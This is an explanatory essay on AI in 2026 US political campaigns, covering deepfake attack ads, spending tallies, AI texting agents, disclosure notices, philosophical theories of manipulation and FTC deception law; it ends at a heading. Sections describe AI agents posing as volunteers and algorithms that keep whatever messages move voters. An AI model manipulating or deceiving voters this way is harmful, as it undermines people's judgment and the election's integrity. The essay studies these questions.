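# AI in political campaigning: the line between persuasion and manipulation

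## How do campaigns use AI to reach voters?

Political campaigns use artificial intelligence to write and edit their material, produce advertisements and hold conversations with individual voters. In the United States, the practice grew from a novelty into an ordinary campaign expense between the 2024 presidential election and the November 2026 midterms. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. For the 2026 cycle, the group had found more than $137 million by 11 October.

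Campaigns exist to change minds, so an AI-made message is not objectionable merely because it changes someone's mind; it should be judged by how it does so. Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice by giving reasons, evidence or open appeals that the person can weigh. Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief through a false statement or a misleading impression. Manipulation, which includes deception, is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.

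### Three uses of AI

Most campaign use of AI is internal. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that staff and consultants use it to draft ad scripts, analyse data and write fundraising emails. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 per cent of respondents used AI at work at least once a week, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. The consultant Matt Lusty told Deseret News (2026) that many of his colleagues also use it to draft speeches, write social media statements and research opponents.

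Some of the tools campaigns use internally do more than draft text. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a platform that builds a pool of simulated voters for a given area. Republican operatives poll these simulated voters about a candidate, or test an ad on them before paying to run it. They also load polls and news stories into another platform, MiroFish, and ask how an event such as the end of the Iran war would move opinion. Voters never interact with this software. A person in the campaign normally decides what goes out, and whether AI drafted an email has little bearing on whether its contents are true. But Ben Haynes, a strategist who spoke to Deseret News, thinks candidates should limit AI-written speeches and mail even if voters become unable to detect them, because campaigns ought to be about people.

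Campaigns also use AI to produce what voters see and hear. Rogelberg notes a mundane use, replacing stock footage of a handshake. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, used AI to make an obviously fictional scene in which the Tooth Fairy cannot afford to pay children in "Kathy Hochul's New York". *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) includes this example along with many harsher ones.

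Deepfakes cause most of the trouble with this output. A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio clip, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, ran an ad in which a synthetic Governor Josh Shapiro discusses taxes, abortion and data centres. In Michigan, an outside group placed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photograph. A deepfake need not include invented speech. One scene showed Zach Dembo, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Kentucky, only staring into the camera. He complained to Solender that he had expected opponents to lie about his record but not about his appearance.

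Accounts differ on how much campaigns used AI-generated material for anything but attacks. In June, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) described campaigns as using AI almost exclusively for attack ads. By September, Brumfiel's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (2026) reported that many candidates also used it to improve their own image. Campaigns may have found more uses for AI over the summer. Flattering uses are also likely to attract less notice, since opponents have much more reason to publicise a deepfake than a harmless image.

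The remaining use is conversation. An AI agent is a language-model system that holds its own exchanges with voters by text, phone or chat on a campaign's behalf. Deseret News reports that one firm, Convos, texted more than a million voters for an outside group in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, which led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Phone agents that try to win votes for Republicans were still "on the horizon" in April, according to Axios. (A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which a voter consults unprompted, is a separate matter, because no campaign directs its answers.)

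An agent differs from an ad in ways that matter to regulators and journalists. A sponsor approves an ad once, and opponents and reporters can watch it. An agent composes each reply after the voter has written, so the campaign can approve its instructions and source material but not, in practice, every sentence. Two voters may receive different arguments. Campaigns can also learn from these conversations. Convos gives its clients detailed reports on the questions and frustrations that voters raise.

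### Who speaks, and what a notice reveals

Candidates' own campaigns are the most visible sponsors of AI-generated ads. In the Republican Senate primary in Texas, Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, made an early AI ad against Senator John Cornyn, a 40-second clip of Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Cornyn replied in March with an entirely AI-generated video of Paxton. Party committees also sponsor ads, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, to a county party in northern Virginia that released three AI-generated ads against the state's governor. Small organisations can make these ads because the technology is cheap and easy to get, according to Brady Smith, a Republican strategist quoted in The Express Tribune (2026).

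Outside groups make up the rest. Many are super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot contribute to candidates. Others are advocacy groups such as Citizens for Sanity, which posted six AI-made videos mocking James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, and did not answer PolitiFact's questions about them. The sponsor's identity matters partly because voters can punish a candidate at the polls for a dishonest ad but cannot vote against an outside group.

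A message can carry three different notices, which people often confuse in public debate. A sponsor notice, the "paid for by" line, identifies who paid for the message. An AI disclaimer discloses that AI made or altered the content. A machine-identity notice discloses that the other party in a conversation is software. A legal requirement to include any of these notices is called a disclosure mandate.

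Each of these notices discloses a different fact. A viewer who learns that a super PAC paid for a video still does not know whether the scene in it happened. The Michigan ad against El-Sayed carried a written and spoken disclaimer, quoted by Solender, that AI had made it "in whole or in part". Viewers could not tell from this which part AI had made, or whether the ad's accusation was fair. A voter who knows that she is texting with a machine may not know who chose its talking points. Tom Carroll, co-founder of Convos, which sells such machines, argues that this kind of outreach will work only if campaigns are open about using AI rather than volunteers.

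Sponsors have also begun to experiment with the format of AI-generated ads. In Garrity's ad, a synthetic Shapiro delivers the disclaimer, accurately stating that AI created the ad, "thanks to big, beautiful data centers", and then makes a damaging admission about campaign donations.

### How much AI advertising there was in 2026

The best public count of AI ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, whose directors are political scientists at three American institutions. Its staff find the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and looking for deepfakes and other AI visuals in the ads they already track. The team checks each likely case that a coder flags. AdImpact, a commercial ad-tracking firm, estimates what each ad cost to run. The project published its first results in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a much larger tally in September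 in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Rogelberg and Greenwood both report the October figures. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a final total from Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck does not name the tracker behind that total, but the figure is consistent with the Wesleyan series and its 2024 baseline.

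| Count published in 2026 | Ads | Spending | From Republican or allied sponsors | From Democratic or allied sponsors | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 18% of ads | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending | 31% |
| October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads | 27% |
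| November | not given | $187 million | 90% of ads | not given | not given |

All of these numbers are minimums. No federal rule requires sponsors to label AI content, and many states don't require it either. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that his team catches obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but misses subtler ones. The totals cover ads on broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital venues, but not conversations by text message. They also measure what sponsors paid to place ads, so they omit videos that campaigns post to their own accounts, which can spread widely for free.

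The growth is real, though the series probably overstates its speed. In May the project's coders had only just started, and the team relied mainly on news reports and disclaimers to find ads. By September staff were finding ads themselves. Better searching would raise the count even if campaigns had changed nothing. But 20 of the 33 ads in the May tally had first run since the beginning of April, which suggests a real surge in the spring.

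The same caution applies to the falling share of ads with a disclaimer. Searching for disclaimers turns up labelled ads, so the early sample leaned towards them, and some of the drop from 48 to 27 per cent may reflect a less lopsided search. For the same reason, the true share of labelled ads could be even lower. The September figures also show that sponsors spent more per ad on those without an AI disclaimer, roughly $550,000 compared with $350,000 for each labelled ad. Unlabelled ads made up 69 per cent of the total but accounted for 78 per cent of the spending.

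This is a small share of all political advertising. The May total was about 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion that sponsors had by then spent on races for Congress and governor. The September total is a little under 3 per cent of the almost $3 billion that the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) gives for the cycle up to 9 August. The true share is lower, because the AI count covers a later period than the spending figure. AdImpact projected in June that all ad buying for the midterms, including ballot measures and other contests, would reach $11.6 billion, of which $187 million is about 1.6 per cent.

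### Why most of it was Republican

Republicans had more money for advertising overall, but not nearly enough to explain their lead in AI ads. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), sponsors spent $267 million for Republican Senate candidates and $196 million for Democratic ones in the two weeks to 11 October, a ratio of about four to three. Among AI ads counted by that date, Republican sponsors outnumbered Democratic ones by nearly seven to one.

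Democrats use AI too. In the consultants' survey, 64 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats used it daily. The gap between the parties is much larger in AI-generated ads, so a good explanation has to be about ads in particular. Axios reports that Democratic operatives worry about privacy and their own jobs, and that the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude while permitting Gemini, but these facts mostly concern office work. It also gives two reasons that apply directly to ads. Republicans find AI ads cheaper and easier to make, and the White House has set an example by posting AI-generated attacks on the president's critics. Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, defended his deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff by telling Axios that his team was "doing it just like the White House".

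Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan directors, attributes the pattern to the audience. He told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt a technology that might offend their own supporters, and that Republican voters, whose leaders have championed the AI industry, are more likely to react to an AI ad with indifference or approval. This explains the pattern better than thrift does, since AI ads are just as cheap for Democrats. Republican voters' tolerance may not last, however. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63 per cent of Republicans opposed the building of data centres in their area. The count may also overstate the gap somewhat, because it detects deepfakes more easily than less visible uses of AI and would miss Democrats who kept to the latter.

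### What people disagree about

Campaigns can use the same software to inform voters about a candidate's record, dramatise a complaint about the cost of living, or show a senator confessing to something he never did. Almost everyone accepts some of these uses and rejects others, but people disagree about what makes a use wrong.

People depicted in AI-generated ads object to the fabrication. Talarico told NBC that the ads against him "are lying about a candidate in this race", and Shapiro's spokesman called Garrity's ad dishonest even though it disclosed that it was made with AI. Sponsors defend the substance of their ads. The group behind the El-Sayed ad told CNN that it was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements and documented reporting", in effect arguing that an invented scene can convey a true claim, as a cartoon does. Some Republican operatives told Axios that most voters can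 now tell real from fake, but warned of a backlash against campaigns that try to fool them.

Ridout argues that even voters who know an ad is synthetic may absorb the misinformation in it, and that others may conclude they can believe nothing at all. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, expresses a similar worry in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), saying that Americans are already losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true and that AI speeds the loss. On that view, an ad could harm the public at large without changing any votes.

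The election result does not show which of these positions is right. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that the ads failed to sway voters, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race. His victory is weak evidence about the ads' effect, because a candidate can win despite ads that lose him votes. It is no evidence about whether the ads were honest, because ads can try to deceive voters and fail.

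Greenwood reports an October poll by the consultants' association's foundation in which 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. 84 per cent also rejected using AI to generate a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. Julie Sweet of the association took the message to be "Don't use AI to deceive me". That explains the first answer better than the second. A candidate who approves a synthetic copy of her own voice reading her own script has not misstated her own views or her opponent's. Either the respondents think it deceptive to pretend that she spoke, or they object to synthetic speech for some other reason.

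## When does persuasion become manipulation?

A synthetic copy of a candidate's own voice may be objectionable for some reason other than the pretence that she spoke, but a definition of deception would not identify that reason. Philosophers of manipulation work on this wider problem. They mostly agree that giving people reasons is an acceptable way to influence them, and that threatening people until they have no real choice is coercion, but they disagree about the kinds of influence in between.

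The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends separating three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. Showing that a campaign ad fits a definition of manipulation does not settle whether running it was wrong, because the campaign could admit that the ad was manipulative and still defend it as the only way to beat a dangerous opponent.

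Campaigns were influencing voters in doubtful ways long before they had AI, and their ordinary methods make a good test of any definition. Consider four examples:

- An attack ad sets unflattering photographs of an opponent to frightening music while an announcer reads out accurate quotations.
- A canvasser flatters a woman on her doorstep until she wants to please him.
- A leaflet announces that deaths from a certain disease have tripled under the mayor. They have, from one to three in a city of 100,000.
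- A campaign learns from commercial data that one voter worries about paying for her father's care, and writes to her about nothing else.

### Getting round reason

A common view is that manipulation bypasses reason altogether. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this standard is very hard to meet. By that standard, none of the four campaigns manipulates anyone, because the voter thinks about her choice throughout.

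Defining manipulation as any influence that works by something other than reasons is too broad, because it includes wearing a good suit to an interview. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) gives the example of Churchill's wartime speeches, many of which aimed to stir emotion and which it seems implausible to call manipulative for that reason. A defender of the definition can answer that emotions are often reasonable responses to events, so an appeal to them need not bypass reason. But she then has to explain which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is more or less the question the definition was meant to answer.

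Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He keeps the word "sufficiently" because the definition would otherwise include a friend's cheerful tone of voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of couples. The word also lets him treat manipulation as a matter of degree. By this definition, the attack ad is manipulative to the extent that its music and photographs take the place of argument. Sunstein also discusses a health warning much like the leaflet and counts it as mildly manipulative even though it is true. Whoever chose "tripled" over "rose by two" wanted to alarm people and trigger fast, automatic thinking, rather than the slower thinking that would lead them to ask how many deaths there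 were.

Sunstein deliberately leaves open how much reflection is sufficient, and says the answer depends partly on the setting. He gives campaigns more latitude than governments, reasoning that everyone knows a campaign wants votes. That argument is fair for a television ad but weaker when a voter is texting with an AI agent she takes for a volunteer, since she may not realise what sort of exchange she is in.

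The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, thinks that definitions of this type include too much. People often reason badly without noticing, and sometimes persuade others with the same bad reasoning. A man who sincerely passes on a sloppy argument to his neighbour does little to engage her powers of reflection, but he has not manipulated her. Sunstein limits manipulation to intentional efforts, but that excludes such cases only if the person must intend to avoid reflection, which his definition doesn't require.

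Other philosophers have abandoned the idea of bypassing and say that manipulation turns a person's reasoning against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Massimo Renzo, in which the manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, using a plan that works only if she keeps reasoning. This account fits deepfakes rather well. A viewer who takes the synthetic Josh Shapiro for the real one, hears him admit to something damaging and decides to vote against him has drawn a sensible conclusion from a false premise. But the account is difficult to apply because people have several kinds of reasons. An ad about tax cuts might help a voter respond to reasons of self-interest while distracting her from moral ones, and it is unclear whether that would count as manipulation.

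### Planting a faulty belief or emotion

*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the view that manipulation is trickery as the most influential account. Noggle set it out in 1996. On this view, a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. Deception is the kind of manipulation that produces a false belief.

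This test gives a better answer about fear. The attack ad manipulates viewers only if it makes them more afraid of the opponent than he deserves. The same test can separate Churchill from a demagogue. It also explains why people still argue about the 1964 "Daisy" ad, in which Lyndon Johnson's campaign showed a small child counting petals just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a war. People who think the fear was reasonable have much less reason to call the ad manipulative.

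Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether the fear is reasonable. Noggle's early account, like a similar one by Claudia Mills, uses the influencer's own standards, so a manipulator is someone who offers what he himself regards as a bad reason. On this view, a zealot who sincerely believes his own wild exaggerations cannot manipulate anyone with them. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which an honest campaigner who has misjudged the danger counts as a manipulator. Both results are uncomfortable. Noggle also raises a problem with applying the subjective standard to politics, where dozens of people may have worked on one ad. The scriptwriter may think the ad's argument is worthless while the candidate believes every word.

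Keith Dowding, a political theorist, sets conditions for persuasion that isn't manipulative. The persuader must offer the reasons that convinced him and appeal only to emotions that he really feels, on the same grounds. Noggle illustrates the emotional requirement with a politician who opposes immigration because new citizens might vote for the other party, but who tells voters to fear immigrants as criminals. Dowding's test rightly rules out that appeal, but it looks too strict for the message about the father's care. Suppose the staffer who writes it supports the candidate for her climate policy and has no interest in care costs. Even if he describes her care plan accurately to someone who needs it, he fails the test because the plan isn't what convinced him.

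Dowding does not have to call that manipulation. His conditions are meant to guarantee that a message that meets them is not manipulative, but a message that fails them may not be manipulative either. Most competent canvassing is probably what Nathanial Klemp calls "strategic persuasion", a middle ground that falls short of open deliberation but still has a legitimate place in politics.

The trickery account has more trouble explaining why the flatterer is manipulative. His compliments may be sincere, and the woman on the doorstep may have no false belief or misplaced emotion but find it awkward to refuse him. Charm, nagging and peer pressure all seem to work without tricking anybody, yet people call them manipulative. Some philosophers therefore add pressure as a separate form of manipulation. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient agrees to take a drug because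 the doctor will be upset if he refuses.

Adding "or pressure" covers the cases without explaining what they have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that the victim makes a mistake in all of them. The victim of trickery adopts a faulty state of mind, and the victim of pressure acts against her own better judgment. If the woman promises her vote to the nice young man while still thinking his candidate is worse, she makes the second kind of mistake. But people can give way to pressure for good reasons. If a neighbour nags a voter for a week to put up a yard sign, and she agrees because she values the friendship more than the election, she has not obviously made a mistake.

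### Hiding the influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "hidden influence" that affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It typically works by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, such as a mental shortcut, a gap in their information or a moment of distress.

This definition was written with targeted messages in mind, and it handles them better than its rivals do. The voter with the ailing father may take the campaign's letter for a general mailing, because she cannot see that someone chose the subject for her or what they knew when they chose it. Cambridge Analytica became notorious for doing this on a much larger scale. Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation* that the company built psychological profiles from people's online behaviour and used them to try to influence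 their attitudes and emotions. If its targets could not tell this was happening, the practice was manipulative on this account, whatever its effect.

Robert Goodin had proposed a related definition for politics in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980). According to Noggle, Goodin defines manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning the choice they would otherwise have made. The requirement that it go against their will produces odd results in an election. A deepfake that fools an undecided voter into opposing El-Sayed would count as manipulation, but the same deepfake would not if it were shown to a committed opponent who believed it and voted exactly as he always intended.

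Both definitions seem to leave out manipulation that is done openly. The Daisy ad's purpose was obvious, as are those of the attack ad and the guilt trip, and Noggle doubts that the Daisy ad's appeal to fear was deceptive. Defenders of the hidden-influence view answer that a person who knows someone is trying to influence her can take that into account, and that if she gives in anyway, she has acted on a bad reason but made her own decision. This answer is fairly persuasive for guilt trips but less so for the music in the attack ad, because a viewer can know exactly what an ad is for and still not notice how the music affects her.

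Concealment is also hard to measure, since nobody sees all the influences on their own choices. A sensible test is whether voters' ordinary assumptions about who is addressing them, and why, are correct, even if they don't know how music affects them. The attack ad passes if it names its sponsor, but a chatty text from "Sarah" fails if Sarah is an AI agent.

Even so, the definition could cover much of normal campaigning. Canvassers have always kept notes on the people they visit, and a voter seldom knows why the man at her door brought up schools. A defender of the definition can narrow it by asking whether the campaign treated what it knew about a voter as a weakness. For example, two campaigns might hold the same data about a worried daughter. One tells her about a care plan, which is useful to her. The other exploits her by waiting until the hospital bill arrives and then sending her an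 alarming message while she is too frightened to compare the candidates.

### A definition for elections

Christiano argues that most definitions of manipulation focus on the manipulator's ethics and so fit democracy poorly. He does not expect anyone to find a complete definition, so he offers a sufficient condition, which identifies clear cases and leaves others open. One person wrongfully manipulates another if he moves her towards a belief or decision through flawed reasoning, knowing that this works because she is unaware of the flaw or cannot correct it. Their purposes must also conflict, so that without the flaw she would have reached a belief or decision he does not want.

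He then adapts this to campaigns. "Objective" manipulation happens when a group sets in motion a process that takes advantage of flaws in many people's reasoning. The group need not intend to damage anyone's judgment, provided it welcomes the result. It also need not succeed often. If a message moves one person in a thousand and reaches 10 million, it has moved 10,000. (Christiano's own figure is .001 per cent, which would give 100.)

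An unusual consequence is that whether a message is manipulative depends on who receives it. He compares an academic looking at Amazon's book recommendations with a frightened patient looking at recommendations for urgent treatment. The academic knows the field and ignores most of what he sees. The patient knows little and is short of time, so a seller who wanted to push the most expensive option could more or less make the decision for him. Similarly, the leaflet about tripled deaths would manipulate a reader who cannot find the underlying numbers, but would only irritate an epidemiologist. Tailoring is not wrong in itself either, since a campaign could use the same data to find people who might change their minds, or to show them arguments they had not heard.

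Unlike some other accounts, Christiano's definition does not count people as manipulated if they had every means of resisting and let themselves be carried away. He accepts that the campaign may have wronged them, and that public debate suffers if this happens often, but he regards it as a different problem. That seems too quick when the campaign has worked hard to make them careless. The definition is also awkward to apply, because somebody has to judge which voters could not have been expected to see through a message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry, that people can use the charge of manipulation to dismiss the choices of those outside the elite. Christiano answers that differences in political knowledge come from people's jobs and schooling, not from innate intelligence.

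### True messages and false ones

A typical undisclosed deepfake is both deceptive and manipulative. Its sponsor hopes viewers will believe that a fabricated event happened and vote accordingly. In other cases, one can occur without the other.

A true statement can deceive. A leaflet can be accurate in every word and still leave a reader with the false belief that a disease is now a serious danger in her city, as its author hoped. A true statement can also manipulate without deceiving. If a campaign sends an accurate message about a candidate's plan to a woman who is panicking about her father, she may believe nothing false about the candidate, the plan or her father's prospects, but the campaign has used her panic to stop her from looking any further.

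A volunteer may give a voter the wrong closing time for her polling place because the county's website was out of date. She is as badly informed as if he had lied, and she may miss her chance to vote. But he has not manipulated her, because he was trying to help her do what she wanted. People would not ordinarily call this deception either, although advertising law can treat a claim as deceptive regardless of intent.

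Disclosed deepfakes fall between these cases. A viewer who takes in the disclaimer on Stacy Garrity's ad knows that the scene with Shapiro was staged, but watching him appear to make a damaging admission may still lower the viewer's opinion of him. Those who define manipulation as hidden influence have little to object to here, as long as the disclaimer was clear. On Noggle's account, it matters whether Shapiro deserves the lower opinion, which depends on whether the accusation about his donations is fair. A cartoon that conveys a true criticism may be harmless, so sponsors who defend their deepfakes by comparing them to cartoons also need their criticism to be true.

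### Can software manipulate anyone?

Almost all of these accounts assume that the manipulator has a mind. According to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, most philosophers think a manipulator must intend, perhaps unconsciously, to get the target to do something, and must have too little concern for the target as an agent. Algorithms do not seem to have intentions, and the people who build them may have no wish to manipulate.

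The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different content and notifications and keeps whichever increase some behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. Such an algorithm could easily end up using tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Philosophers have suggested either dropping the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keeping it and denying that the algorithm manipulates. Some prefer to say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like".

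Michael Klenk redefines manipulation as carelessness. On his view, a manipulator tries to influence someone without caring whether the method shows that person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. An algorithm that selects messages purely by results fits that description exactly. But the definition is too broad, because it also covers an AI agent that sends a voter a sound and relevant argument only because that argument tested best. The voter still receives a good reason, even though the agent didn't choose the argument for that. Christiano discusses a human version of this case, in which a persuader gives excellent reasons but would have used any other means that worked. He thinks such a person is manipulative but doubts that the person has manipulated anyone.

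Computer scientists have tried to make the question easier to test. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues divide it into four parts: whether the system's objective gives it an incentive to change people, whether it acts as though it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether it harms them. They treat intent as something observers can judge from a system's behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether the system has a mind. Harm is difficult to judge in an election, because the two parties would not agree that a voter who switches candidates has been harmed.

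In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind classify influence by how it works. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. An auditor could apply this distinction to a transcript without knowing what anybody intended, which helps when an agent writes a new reply to every voter. But the distinction derives from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, and it has the same hard cases. For example, an agent's friendliness could be good manners or a way to make the voter less wary, and the transcript might look the same.

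For campaigns, the gap in intention is narrower than the general puzzle suggests. A campaign that deploys an agent does intend to win votes. What may be missing is any intention to win them by flattery or fear. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation does not need so much. It is enough that someone aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about how. That describes a campaign which tells an agent to win people over and never checks what it says to them. Whether the agent itself manipulates can then remain a question for philosophers, because there is a person to hold responsible. (What campaigns should be free to do with such agents is a further matter, and depends on evidence about how the agents change minds.)

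### What the wrong might be

The simplest answer is that manipulation harms its target. Sunstein builds on John Stuart Mill's argument that people usually know their own interests better than outsiders do. A manipulator overrides that knowledge, often for his own benefit. Sunstein's later *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) compares some manipulators to thieves and argues for a moral right against manipulation. He is more cautious about a legal right, which could easily be too vague or too broad, and would start by banning the worst practices.

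Harm cannot be the whole explanation, though. If a campaign tricked a voter into supporting the candidate who would do most for her, she would lose nothing, but most people would still think the campaign had wronged her.

Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is to a voter's autonomy, her ability to make decisions that are really her own. Mills similarly writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". The political scientist William Gorton applied this criticism to turnout experiments that sent people canned messages. He argued that the content did not matter to the senders as long as it got people to the polls. Using software that tests thousands of replies and keeps the most effective ones would take this attitude much further.

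Sarah Buss disputes the claim that manipulation undermines autonomy. She argues that its victims still make a choice, and that some manipulation is normal and even valuable, as in courtship, her main example. Her critics reply that people who act on false information are less able to achieve their own aims, which is a loss of autonomy in at least one sense, and that people more or less agree to the games of courtship. Voters may likewise have agreed to some exaggeration, but it would be hard to argue that they have agreed to fabricated confessions, which almost all of them reject in polls.

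Christiano thinks manipulation is wrong mainly because it damages equality among citizens. People whose jobs involve law and policy pick up political knowledge in the course of their work, and more of it from their friends, who tend to have similar jobs. People in routine jobs mostly rely on television and social media. The same divide affects who pays for campaigns, since advertising and data are expensive and the well-off supply most of the money. Better-off citizens therefore have both the means to manipulate and some protection against manipulation, while people in routine jobs have neither. If this is right, the wrong remains even when both parties use the same tactics, because the inequality is between groups of citizens rather than between parties. It also calls for different remedies, and Christiano recommends better schools in poor neighbourhoods, stronger unions and more democratic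 workplaces, along with changes to platforms' algorithms. He describes his argument as extremely speculative, and wrote it when research on algorithmic campaigning had barely begun.

Benn and Lazar (2021) similarly argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that objections to automated influence are stronger when they concern the structure of society than when they concern what one party does to another.

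A final group of theorists worries about the collective decision. An election is supposed to show what the public wants, and a government takes its authority from that. James Fishkin objects that manipulation distorts the public will for political advantage. Assaf Sharon goes further, saying that manipulated opinions are not judgments, since they "express no independent will". Secrecy makes the problem worse because, as Gorton pointed out, reporters and fact-checkers cannot keep up with messages that each reach a small slice of the electorate. An AI agent's conversations may reach only one person each. Fishkin's remedy is more deliberation among citizens. Sharon doubts that it would work, because people would bring their distorted opinions to the discussion, which would also offer new chances to manipulate them.

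Sophie Gibert argues that no wrong is specific to manipulation. When manipulation is wrong, she says, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, and people can answer the moral questions without defining manipulation. This would suit legislators, who could simply protect voters from lies and candidates from impersonation. But Gibert has to show that every wrongful case infringes a right, which is easy enough for a deepfake confession but much harder for an attack ad that sets accurate quotations to frightening music.

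## What does advertising law count as deception, and why are political ads exempt?

Commercial advertising law is a model for legislators who want to protect voters from lies without first defining manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertisers, enforces a statute that forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress did not define those words, so the agency and the courts worked out their meaning case by case. In a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) combined the principles from these cases into a single test.

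### The three parts of the test

The Commission will find an ad deceptive if:

- it contains a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- it would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- the misleading point is material, which means that it is likely to affect what those consumers choose or do.

A representation can be express or implied. An omission counts if the advertiser leaves out something people need to know to avoid a false impression, as when a dealer sells a nearly new car at close to list price without mentioning that its earlier use may have lowered its value. "Practice" covers conduct around a sale. The Commission acted against encyclopedia salespeople who misled householders about why they had come to the door, even though the householders learned the truth before they bought anything. In all these cases the Commission need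 only show that people were likely to be misled, not that anyone was.

Advertisers are not liable for every foolish misreading. The FTC observed in 1963 that bakers can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark. But an ad is deceptive if it misleads even "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. When an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the ad. Its example is a cure marketed to the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises. This approach is close to Christiano's view that whether a message is manipulative depends on who receives it.

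Materiality is often easy to prove because the Commission presumes it for express claims, implied claims that the advertiser meant to make, and claims that the advertiser knew to be false. The Commission also presumes that claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics are material. Advertisers can offer evidence against these presumptions, but they cannot argue that buyers' preferences are silly, because the Commission does not judge whether those preferences are sensible.

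The Commission generally leaves "puffing" alone, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously.

### Net impression and small print

The Commission judges an ad by its net impression, meaning the overall impression it leaves. An appeals court described this in 1963 as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". For example, Listerine's manufacturer claimed on the label that the mouthwash killed germs by the million, and mentioned colds and sore throats immediately afterward. The Commission found that this pairing led buyers to believe Listerine could prevent or cure colds. A company that sold medicine with the leaflet about tripled deaths would probably also be found to have deceived buyers.

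Pictures and sound also contribute to the net impression, so the Commission could consider an ad's frightening music, but it would still have to identify a false belief that the music helped create. If the music only made viewers more afraid than the facts justified, Noggle might call the ad manipulative, but it would not legally count as deceptive.

Small print seldom corrects a false impression, because few people read it. In a case against the supermarket chain Giant Food, the examiner found that very few readers would look at the disclaimer. In another, the advertiser's own expert testified that people would typically spend a few seconds at most on the ads. Advertisers also cannot correct a false claim with a token disclaimer. Listerine's maker said in its ads that the product would not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds, and the Commission held that the disclaimer did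 not correct the false message.

Some notices are enough to prevent deception. The FTC accepted fine print in an ad by the manufacturer Litton for a qualification that few readers would have cared about. It also excused a possibly misleading headline about a contest, because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. The test is whether people are likely to take in the correction, so it is not enough for an advertiser to show that the correction was there.

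### The sandpaper that was plexiglass

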